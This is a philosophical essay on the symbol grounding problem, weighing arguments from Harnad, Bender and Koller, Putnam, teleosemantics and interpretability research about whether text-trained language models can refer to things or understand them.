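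He proposed starting with the senses. An iconic representation is an internal copy of what reaches the eyes or ears, and comparing two such copies lets an animal tell one horse from another. A categorical representation keeps only the features that distinguish horses from things that might be mistaken for them, such as mules and donkeys. A neural network could learn these features from examples, with feedback about the correct name. Once "horse" and "stripes" are connected to the senses in this way, "zebra" can get its meaning from the description "horse with stripes", and someone who had never seen a zebra could use that description to recognise one.

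This supports the requirement of sensory experience. Harnad mentions a history of interacting with objects, but the feedback in his proposed network only gives the name of the object it is shown. A network trained on labeled photographs gets the same kind of feedback, from labels that people supply. Its training does not depend on the consequences of actions, such as what happens when somebody feeds the horse.

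*The Vector Grounding Problem* points out that Harnad's original target was symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules, whereas Searle meant his argument to cover neural networks as well. Harnad even denied that neural networks were symbol systems in his sense. His dictionary is still a good comparison for a text-trained model, because the model receives only words. But Harnad did not prove that the impossible version is impossible, though he thought it was, and a library contains many more clues than a dictionary, including calendars, recipes, maps in words and accounts of what people did and why.

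### The octopus and the bear

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that language models can't learn meaning from text. As Millière and Buckner explain, Bender and Koller distinguish meaning from form, the observable marks of language. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intention that someone uses it to express, and understanding as the ability to get from e to i. For example, someone who says "It's cold in here" may intend to get the window closed.

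In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus on the seabed taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at detecting patterns and learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. It manages small talk, but then the other islander reports that a bear is attacking her and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, which are all she has. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with anything.

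Bender and Koller infer that the octopus never understood the earlier messages either. They argue that a learner that has seen only expressions can't work out how those expressions relate to something it has never seen, so a model trained on form alone can't learn meaning, however much training data it gets.

The bear attack is a poor test of this conclusion, because the octopus may fail for lack of information. Two people on tropical islands might never have discussed bears. An English speaker who had no idea how to fight a large animal would fail too, although she would understand the request perfectly. If the cable also carried every book about bears, camping and weapons, the octopus would probably give better advice, even though it would still never have seen a stick. The other islander can't see the bear or the sticks either, and would have to rely on the message and what he already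 knew.

Bender and Koller tried a similar request on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got no useful advice. Chatbots now answer such requests well. They have usually been trained on human preferences and outcomes as well as text, and often on images, so their success isn't a pure test of what text can teach. Still, training on outcomes, such as whether code passes unit tests, is unlikely to have taught them about bears.

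A defender of the octopus argument can say that the chatbots only repeat what people have written about bears, and ask to test them on stranger emergencies. That is reasonable, but it makes the dispute about how well a model generalises, which experiments can settle. The defender can instead say that good answers never show understanding. Then it does not matter how well a model answers about the bear, and the argument is much the same as Searle's Chinese room. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021) were more cautious. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, they found no definitive reason to think that future models could understand language or that they could not.

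Without the bear example, the argument depends on the claim that intentions are absent from text. They are absent from many single sentences, but people also write things like "She said it was cold because she wanted him to close the window." Novels are full of such explanations. A model could learn from them which intentions usually go with which expressions, just as it can learn about experiments from reports. Bender and Koller could answer that the model would only be linking expressions to other expressions that describe intentions, which is the same problem as in Harnad's dictionary example. That is a reason to want some link to things outside language, but not a reason to require the learner to act. Bender and Koller also allow that pairing text with other data, such as code with the results of tests, might make meaning learnable.

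### Matching words with things

In *Grounding the Vector Space of an Octopus* (2023), Anders Søgaard argued that a learner can establish what words refer to without examples of words paired with things. He thinks the patterns of which concepts occur together are enough. These patterns are stable across languages, and between language and perception, he argued, because people everywhere talk about the same fairly stable world.

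A small example shows how this might work. Suppose a learner without language has often seen fire and smoke together, sometimes smoke and rain, and rarely fire and rain. It then overhears a language with three words. "Blik" and "dax" often occur together, "dax" and "wug" sometimes do, and "blik" and "wug" rarely do. The only translation that fits is "blik" for fire, "dax" for smoke and "wug" for rain, so the learner can work out what the words mean without anyone pointing at the things they name.

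The method fails if the pattern has a symmetry. If smoke appeared with rain as rarely as fire did, "blik" and "dax" could be swapped and every count would still fit. Compass directions have the same problem because the relations between "north", "east", "south" and "west" stay the same if the whole map rotates. In Patel and Pavlick's experiment, the model therefore needed a few examples to identify which way was north. Real languages have far more words and far less symmetry than these cases. But the patterns in networks trained on text and those in networks trained on images have so far matched mainly on broad categories, so matching them might identify dogs but not distinguish between breeds.

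Søgaard's argument is a good reply to the claim that somebody must teach a learner which word goes with which thing. It is less convincing as a defence of text alone, because the learner in the example had already seen fire. The octopus could match words only with what it knew from the seabed, and a model trained only on text has seen nothing to match them with. Søgaard could answer that the correspondence between words and things exists whether or not the model can do the matching. Theories of reference differ on whether that is enough for the model's words to refer. In either case, the learner needs no reward and no experience of acting.

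### Learning from assertions

Bender and Koller also argued that a learner could not work out what computer programs mean, even from a large amount of code, if it never saw what the code does when it runs. An obvious objection is that code often contains tests. A line such as "x = 3; assert x == 3" shows what a variable stands for, because programmers usually write assertions that they expect to be true. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, examined how much a learner could get from such assertions.

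Their learner may ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and always gets a true answer. It uses these answers to build a representation μ(e) of each expression e. Afterwards, a procedure δ has to compare the representations without asking anything more. The learner succeeds if, for all expressions e and e′ that can occur in a context κ,

e and e′ have the same value in κ if and only if δ(μ(e), μ(e′), κ) = 1

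In a language of sums, "2+2" has the same value wherever it occurs. A learner can list all the expressions in a fixed order, shortest first, and check whether "2+2" equals "0", then "1", and so on. The first match is "4", which is also the first match for "3+1", so both sums get the same representation. Merrill and colleagues prove that this method works for every language in which an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. They call such languages strongly transparent.

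Even in the positive result, the learner finds out only which expressions stand for the same thing, not what that thing is. If "4", "2+2" and "3+1" all stood for green, and "5" and "2+3" for blue, every answer about whether two expressions are equal would be the same. Merrill and colleagues define understanding by this pattern of equalities, whereas Harnad would ask what connects it to numbers or colours.

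Their second result is that assertions are not always enough when an expression can change its value. Suppose a family of programs contains a function that checks whether a number n is below a hidden limit M. Each program has a different n, so the same function can return true in one program and false in another. The learner asks about n = 10, n = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000, and the answer is always "true". M could be 1,000,001, or there could be no limit. The learner must eventually stop asking and fix its representation. Two possibilities that it cannot tell apart will then give different answers for some larger n.

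Merrill and colleagues conclude that assertions don't always provide enough information for full understanding. That is correct by their definition, but it gives no reason to prefer learning from the world over learning from text. An engineer who ran the programs for chosen values of n would get the same answers and could never rule out a higher limit either, because any learner sees only finitely many cases. Under the same definition, a learner fails if it gives one wrong answer about one enormous number, and people don't understand their own languages that well.

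Natural language breaks several of the assumptions. It is not strongly transparent, because words like "she" and "here" refer to different things in different sentences. The formal model also assumes that an expression's value depends only on the surrounding words, but "the dog" may refer to whichever dog is in the room. People also lie, joke and leave out what everybody knows, and a reader can't query a book to find out whether any two phrases mean the same thing. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claims about natural language, but they expect it to be harder than code. Their work clarifies what text can convey, but it doesn't support any of the three requirements.

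### The case for action

Harnad's recent work offers the clearest argument that words need action to have meaning. He distinguishes direct grounding, in which a learner finds out by trial and error which things belong to a category, from indirect grounding, in which somebody explains a new category in words the learner already understands. Not every word can get its meaning indirectly, because the learner must already understand some words before any explanation can work.

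He and his colleagues have estimated how large the starting point must be. Suppose a dictionary defines six words:

| Word | Words in its definition |
|---|---|
| Large | Small |
| Small | Large |
| Animal | Creature |
| Creature | Animal |
| Elephant | Large, animal |
| Mouse | Small, animal |

A learner who knows only "large" and "animal" can work out the other four. One word would not be enough, because the dictionary contains two separate circles and the learner must already know a word in each. Harnad reports that in real dictionaries about 1,000 words are enough to define all the rest, and that many different sets of that size would work. He cautions that children don't learn in this order and that they need much more direct experience than the minimum.

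Harnad (2025), in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, argues that a language model can't begin to learn meanings from text because it doesn't have even one word connected to the world. He calls what it does "cheating", because it relies on an enormous store of text by people whose words did have that connection. He was responding to *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025), which argues that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it. Harnad agrees that the models lack grounding but denies that they get around the problem. He accepts that a chatbot can still teach a person a new word, as a textbook can, because only the learner has to understand the words in the explanation.

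Harnad thinks direct grounding requires movement as well as senses. He imagines someone shipwrecked on an island where the only food is mushrooms, some of them poisonous. With nobody to ask, the castaway has to eat some and learn from the consequences which features matter. Harnad thinks all categories fundamentally work like this, because knowing a category means being able to do the right thing with the right kind of thing.

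The island example shows that somebody has to eat the mushrooms, but not that the learner does. A second castaway could learn to avoid the red ones by watching the first fall ill after eating them, without acting or being told anything. Harnad's view that knowing a category means being able to act on it is more plausible, but an ability to act need not come from having acted. V-JEPA 2 learned how to move a cup by training on recordings of a robot arm that people were controlling. People born with very little ability to move can also learn to understand speech, although most of them can move a little, so their cases aren't decisive.

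Harnad's own theory also seems to offer language models a way to give their words meaning. If somebody memorised a Chinese dictionary without understanding it and then learned the right thousand words by handling the things they stand for, the memorised definitions should start to make sense. A language model that gained the same abilities through a robot's body should benefit in the same way. *Can Toy Robotic Capacities Make Top-Down Meet Bottom-Up?* rejects this, insisting that grounding has to start with the senses and build up to words. Harnad is right that a robot with a few simple skills would fall far short of a child, but that is an objection to how limited the skills are, not to learning the words first.

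Gauthier and Mordatch (2016), in *A Paradigm for Situated and Goal-Driven Language Learning*, count an agent as understanding language only when it can use language productively to achieve its goals. In their example, an agent that learns about its surroundings only through text has to set down a box of eggs. It asks whether there is a table nearby and puts the box on it. The table is missing a leg, so the box slides off and the eggs break. The agent could have asked about the legs, but it would also have had to ask whether the table was solid and whether it was on fire.

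The broken eggs are a good argument for giving an agent a camera, since one look at the table would have answered all these questions, but they don't show that the agent misunderstood the word "table". The definition requires that an agent can use language to get things done, however it learned to. A text-trained model that had never broken an egg would meet it if it reliably got the eggs onto a sound table.

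## Theories on which a text-trained model could refer and understand

Premise 5 requires a learner to have its own contact with the world, gained by acting and observing the consequences. Several theories of meaning require less. Some hold that a word can refer to a thing because other people have dealt with that thing. Others hold that most of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, and text contains many such relations.

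### Reference through other people

Many people have heard of elms and beeches but can't tell them apart. The philosopher Hilary Putnam observed in 1975 that such a person can still talk about elms. If she points to an elm and says "That's a beech", she is wrong, and she could not be wrong if her word "beech" covered both trees. Her community's usage, including that of experts she would defer to, settles which tree the word refers to, even though her own knowledge doesn't. Philosophers call this view externalism, because it makes reference depend partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

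Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both believed the same things about "water" and drew the same conclusions from those beliefs. The word still referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids each population had been talking about.

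Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply externalism to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* They imagine a student, Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which falsely says that he, rather than Kurt Gödel, proved arithmetic incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would have said nothing about anybody. Unlike the ants, Luke got the name through a chain of speakers and writers that goes back to Peano, and a language model trained on the same sentence got it in the same way.

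The argument that a text-trained model can refer depends on two premises. The first is that a word refers to whatever its history in a speech community leads back to, regardless of what the speaker knows or has experienced. The second is that a language model belongs to such a community. Mandelkern and Linzen defend the first and leave the second open.

The second premise is difficult because a system can pass words on without belonging to the community that uses them. A photocopy of Luke's message also refers to Peano, but nobody thinks the photocopier does. Unlike a photocopier, a language model writes new sentences, answers questions about them and changes its wording when a user corrects it. Mandelkern and Linzen take such ordinary conversation as initial evidence of membership in the community. Someone might also require a member to draw the usual inferences, such as from "This is an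 elm" to "This is a tree", but language models learn relations between words better than anything else.

Intentions are a more serious obstacle. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that a speaker's intentions must determine which of several possible meanings an expression has, and that language models lack the necessary attitudes. For example, whether "bank" in "I'll meet you at the bank" means a riverbank or a financial institution depends on which one the speaker has in mind.

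Mandelkern and Linzen reply that reference requires at most an implicit intention to use a name as other people use it, which a small child can have without any idea of what a speech community is. It can't require the intention to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs, since Luke would then refer to Gödel. According to Millière and Buckner, Putnam himself required an intention like the child's, to refer to the same kind of stuff as other speakers. It is an open question whether a language model has even such a minimal intention.

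Izzy, another of Mandelkern and Linzen's characters, has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with other people is a screen that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to exchange messages on it, including "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that Izzy has joined the speech community and that his words refer. The case is good evidence that members of a speech community don't need to have seen or touched what they talk about. It is weaker evidence about intentions, because we naturally take Izzy's plea to express a wish, and it is unclear whether a language model has anything like wishes.

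The first premise has critics too. In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag denies that a word's history generally grounds its reference, drawing on work about explaining why one thing is so instead of another. If a shop sold only red paint, that would explain why a fence is red instead of blue, but not why anybody painted it. Similarly, the liquid in Earth's lakes might explain why "water" refers to H₂O instead of XYZ without explaining why it refers to anything. If the rest of the explanation lies in the speakers, a model could inherit a word's history and still lack what makes the word refer at all. Mandelkern and Linzen mention another defence, by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, that doesn't require membership. It holds that a model's words refer because the model is causally sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible.

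If externalism applies to language models, premise 5 can't rest on the claim that people's words refer only if they have dealt with the things those words name. Luke can refer to Peano without having met him, as long as somebody did. Externalism has much less bearing on understanding, since Luke has hardly any idea who Peano was.

### Meaning from relations between concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) question whether meaning depends on reference. People understand "perpetual motion machine", although there can't be one, and can reason about a king of San Francisco, although there isn't one. Even when a word has referents, they may not give it its meaning. If a country issued postage stamps made of clear glass, or stamps too small to see, we would still recognise them as stamps because people would pay for them and use them to get letters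 delivered.

Conceptual role theory holds that a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. "Force" in physics, for instance, gets much of its meaning from the equation f = ma, which connects it to mass and acceleration. If the theory is right, we can't infer from a system's training data or training objective whether its states have meaning, because that depends on how the states relate to each other. Premise 5 relies on that inference, from how a system learned to whether it understands.

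The theory supports the case for understanding in language models only if text reveals conceptual roles. Piantadosi and Hill argue that it can, because people's concepts shape what they write. They compare this to physicists inferring gravity from its effect on the Moon's path. They also cite a mathematical result that measuring one variable over time can sometimes recover the state of a system with several variables. For example, a record of a pendulum's position also reveals its speed. AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a practical example. Its data contains no zinc ions, but it often correctly arranges the parts of a protein that would surround one.

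These examples show that a network can recover things missing from its data, but not how much of human thought is preserved in text. The comparison with gravity is also poorly chosen, since the transformer trained on simulated solar systems never learned Newton's law.

A well-known objection is that the same relations can fit more than one world. An encyclopaedia of an invented country could be as coherent as one about France. *The Vector Grounding Problem* asks what picks out the network of representations that suits our world from indefinitely many coherent ones. The Twin Earth thought experiment raises the same difficulty, because "water" has the same role on both planets but refers to a different liquid on each.

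Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, since they treat reference as one optional part of a word's role. In their view, the octopus has part of the meaning of "coconut" but lacks the part that would let it pick one out. This reply is sensible, but in making it they concede that text alone leaves out some of the meaning of many ordinary words. For a few words, text may supply the whole meaning. The meaning of "and", for example, depends entirely on how it combines with other expressions, so a network that had learned those relations would have all of it.

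They also answer the objection about intentions. A model turns internal states into words, and if those states have conceptual roles, its sentences express something, unlike a parrot's. Whether this counts as intending depends on how much planning and desire the word implies. Piantadosi and Hill think large models probably do some implicit planning, though less than people do.

In 2024, the philosopher Reto Gubelmann made the more radical argument that the grounding problem arises only on questionable theories of meaning, such as those on which thinking consists of manipulating inner symbols that then need connecting to the world. If a word's meaning lies in the norms for using it, there is no further connection for grounding to supply. However, many of those norms concern the world. Someone who calls an elm a beech breaks a norm for using "beech", and finding that out requires looking at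 the tree. Gubelmann could reply that most English speakers can't apply this norm unaided either, and comply with it by accepting correction. That seems right, but it makes his view rely on something like Putnam's deference to experts.

### Content from selection

The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think that meaning does require a connection to the world, and that language models can have one. *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which they first released in 2023, distinguishes five things that people call grounding:

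| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Internal records of how dogs look, sound and feel |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | A store of facts about dogs |

Only referential grounding connects a representation of dogs to actual dogs. Harnad proposed sensorimotor grounding, but Mollo and Millière object that a mental image of a dog is itself a representation, so something still has to make it an image of a dog. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind for language models but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

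Mollo and Millière separate reference from the senses by imagining brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would connect the word "dog" with many sights and sounds, and would have far more information about the world than a language model has. But it would still learn only from records of people's lives, so if learning from records rules out reference, this network could not refer either.

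Their own account comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories on which a state's content depends on its function, and its function depends on why evolution or learning kept it. On this account, a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, as smoke does about fire, and selection kept the state because it carried that information. The second condition explains how a representation can be wrong. If evolution kept a neuron because it detects edges, the neuron misrepresents when it fires and there is no edge, whereas smoke without a fire isn't a mistake.

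A language model can meet the first condition indirectly. People who have worked with enriched uranium write about it, and their text carries information about it to the model. Most human readers, who have never been near any, get their information the same way. The second condition is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards predicting the next token correctly, and which token comes next is a fact about text. Mollo and Millière's main answer is preference tuning. Developers ask raters to favour true answers, among other things, so whether an answer earns a reward depends on how the world is. Internal states that help the model answer truthfully then persist because they carry information about the world. On this account, human feedback would itself be a source of grounding, though defenders of premise 5 see it as a poor substitute for contact with the world.

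However, raters reward answers they believe. If they can't check whether a television has 8K resolution, tuning on their verdicts favours internal states that help to make answers convincing. Mollo and Millière can reply that a state may have the function of detecting something and still be wrong most of the time. Prey animals, for example, often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm is less harmful than a missed predator. But this reply assumes that the state already has the function of detecting the truth. Tuning can select for accuracy when raters can check an answer, such as the capital of France, but otherwise it selects for plausibility. On this theory, preference tuning might therefore ground "Paris" without helping to ground "8K".

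Unit tests and measurements fit the theory better, because a program passes or fails regardless of what anyone believes about it. Teleosemantics thus gives a defender of premise 5 a reason to value outcomes as a source of content, but not to think they are the only source.

Pretraining may be another. Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that a network such as Othello-GPT acquires states with the function of tracking the board, because tracking it helps predict the moves. They consider this most plausible in domains with strict rules, but the argument seems to extend to other domains. If a state that tracks Lyon's location helps a model predict what people write about Lyon, training has kept that state for a similar reason.

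On this account, having senses or a body does not guarantee reference. Mollo and Millière argue that CLIP, a network trained to match photographs with captions, does not refer, because they find nothing in its training that would give its states a function directed at the world. This is doubtful, because a state that tracks dogs would help CLIP match a photograph of a dog to its caption. Their example of SayCan, a robot system, is more convincing. A language model breaks an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps for the robot, but the robot's successes and failures never change the model's weights, so the body gives the model's states no new function. In a later summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they contrast SayCan with newer robot systems whose training combines vision, movement and success at tasks. In the paper's final version, from February 2026, they still hold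 that language models can meet both conditions without images or a body.

### A duplicate without a history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, creating an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and chats with his friends. On a teleosemantic theory, Swampman's first thoughts are about nothing, because neither evolution nor learning produced them. Davidson accepted that Swampman would mean nothing by his words, but many philosophers find this absurd and reject any theory that implies it.

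A language model could have such a duplicate too. Suppose a random-number generator happened to produce a file with the same weights as a tuned chatbot. A model run from that file would give the same answers as the chatbot, and every probe and intervention would have the same results. But according to teleosemantics, its states would have no content. An ordinary copy of the chatbot is different, because the original's training explains the copy's weights.

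*Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post, discusses a version of the theory on which Swampman's thoughts have meaning because they still make most sense as a map that something has adjusted to fit the world. The obvious objection is that nothing has adjusted them. The post also offers the reply that whoever tells the story has done the selecting, by choosing a swamp creature with a coherent brain. This ingenious reply confuses the author's choices with events in the story, much as if a novelist's decision that a character will win the lottery made the lottery in the novel unfair.

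Defenders of teleosemantics do better to accept the result and add that Swampman would soon start learning, which would give his thoughts content. The randomly produced chatbot's states would have no content until somebody trained it.

Swampman is just as much of a problem for premise 5, because he has never learned anything from an outcome. If he understands his first conversation, the premise is false. Someone who denies that he understands it must say which kind of history he lacks. It could be learning from outcomes, but it could also be birth into a community of speakers or selection by raters who know the facts.

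### Thought without senses

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues that a being could think without ever having had senses. He calls such a being a pure thinker, and it might think about numbers, logic or its own existence. Zoe, a character invented by the philosopher Uriah Kriegel, comes close to being a pure thinker because she has thoughts but no sensory experience. However, she had sensory experience in the past and still processes sensory information.

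If pure thinkers, which think without having senses, are possible, then a language model's lack of senses doesn't show that it can't think. Chalmers holds that a pure thinker's thoughts get their content from inference and can still be true or false. He contrasts this with Piantadosi and Hill's view, which offers conceptual role as an alternative to content that can be true or false. A pure thinker also need not be conscious, if thought without consciousness is possible.

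As Chalmers notes, strong externalists may deny that such a being could think at all. A more modest objection is that mathematics is the most favourable case for the argument. A being that can think about prime numbers might be unable to think about cows, which can't be defined in purely logical terms. A language model has an advantage over a pure thinker here because it has read what people wrote about cows, and on an externalist theory that may be enough for its word "cow" to refer to them. Chalmers's argument is still a counterexample to premise 5 as a universal claim. If a being without senses or limbs could understand that there is no largest prime, then understanding doesn't always require learning from the consequences of one's actions in the world.

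### Degrees of understanding

No account treats reference as sufficient for understanding. Mollo and Millière note that neurons in the visual cortex can represent edges without understanding anything about them. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) therefore asks what we gain by showing that a model's states refer, if this isn't evidence of understanding. Showing this removes one common reason for denying that the model understands, but a positive case needs other support.

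Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, build one from studies of what happens inside networks. They start from a view widely held among philosophers of knowledge, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three levels:

- Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing, such as "San Francisco's most famous landmark" and "the orange bridge".
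- State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
- Principled understanding finds a rule behind many facts. A network that had memorised the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 would lack it, whereas one that had learned to carry digits would have it.

Their main example of the first level comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Researchers found a pattern of internal activity, called a feature, that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. The feature responded most strongly only when the bridge was present. When asked about its physical form, the model normally answered that it was an AI without one. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

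These tests make it very unlikely that the feature is a by-product, because it responds to references to the bridge and affects what the model writes. They show less about how well the model understands bridges, since a model could have a feature that responds to every description of the bridge and still be unable to predict what would happen if a cable snapped.

Principled understanding is closer to what premise 1 requires. Beckmann and Queloz cite grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. After much more training, it abruptly begins to succeed on new examples and usually becomes simpler by measures of its internal complexity, which suggests that it has replaced the memorised examples with a rule. Beckmann and Queloz also stress that a model's more sophisticated mechanisms work alongside shallow ones, such as memorised phrases and word statistics.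 A model may therefore understand one subject and only imitate understanding of another, so it is a mistake to look for a single verdict on the whole model.

A critic can accept all these findings and still reject the definition. On one rival view, only an agent for whom things can go well or badly understands anything. Such an agent understands "poison" partly because poison could hurt it, and nothing can hurt a language model in that way. One counterexample is a vet who understands a disease that only cattle catch. Defenders can answer that the vet has had other illnesses and knows what being ill is like. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the vet's understanding depend on a general capacity to suffer harm, not on having learned about this disease from its consequences. The view therefore supports a requirement of survival stakes, which is different from premise 5.

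### Questions that evidence can and cannot settle

Researchers were divided on these questions even before ChatGPT. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that about half of the language-processing researchers surveyed in 2022 agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. It also describes Ellie Pavlick's view that the question is ultimately empirical, so researchers should study whether a model's representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide.

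Pavlick is right about several parts of the dispute, including whether models defer to other speakers, which Millière and Buckner want researchers to test. An experimenter could teach a model to misuse an invented name for a tree and then have an expert correct it. A model that defers should change how it uses the name in other conversations that include the correction, and should treat its earlier statements as false. A model that merely imitates might copy the corrected sentence and change nothing else.

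Experiments could also show what preference tuning selects for. Developers could tune copies of one model with raters who share a known false belief, and then check whether the internal states that tuning strengthens follow the facts or the belief. They might follow neither. In their summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states might track features of the world that matter for prediction or reward but don't correspond to any human concept.

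Other questions depend on which theory one accepts. Two people could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether meaning requires reference or whether understanding requires having something at stake. No experiment could distinguish the randomly produced chatbot from the trained one, because they differ only in their history.

Some theories may still be better than others. In the summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière say that a good theory of content should separate content from mere correlation, explain error, and help predict the effects of altering a state. Their own theory explains error well. But the prediction requirement counts against tying content to history, because altering the random chatbot's states would have exactly the same effects as altering the trained one's.
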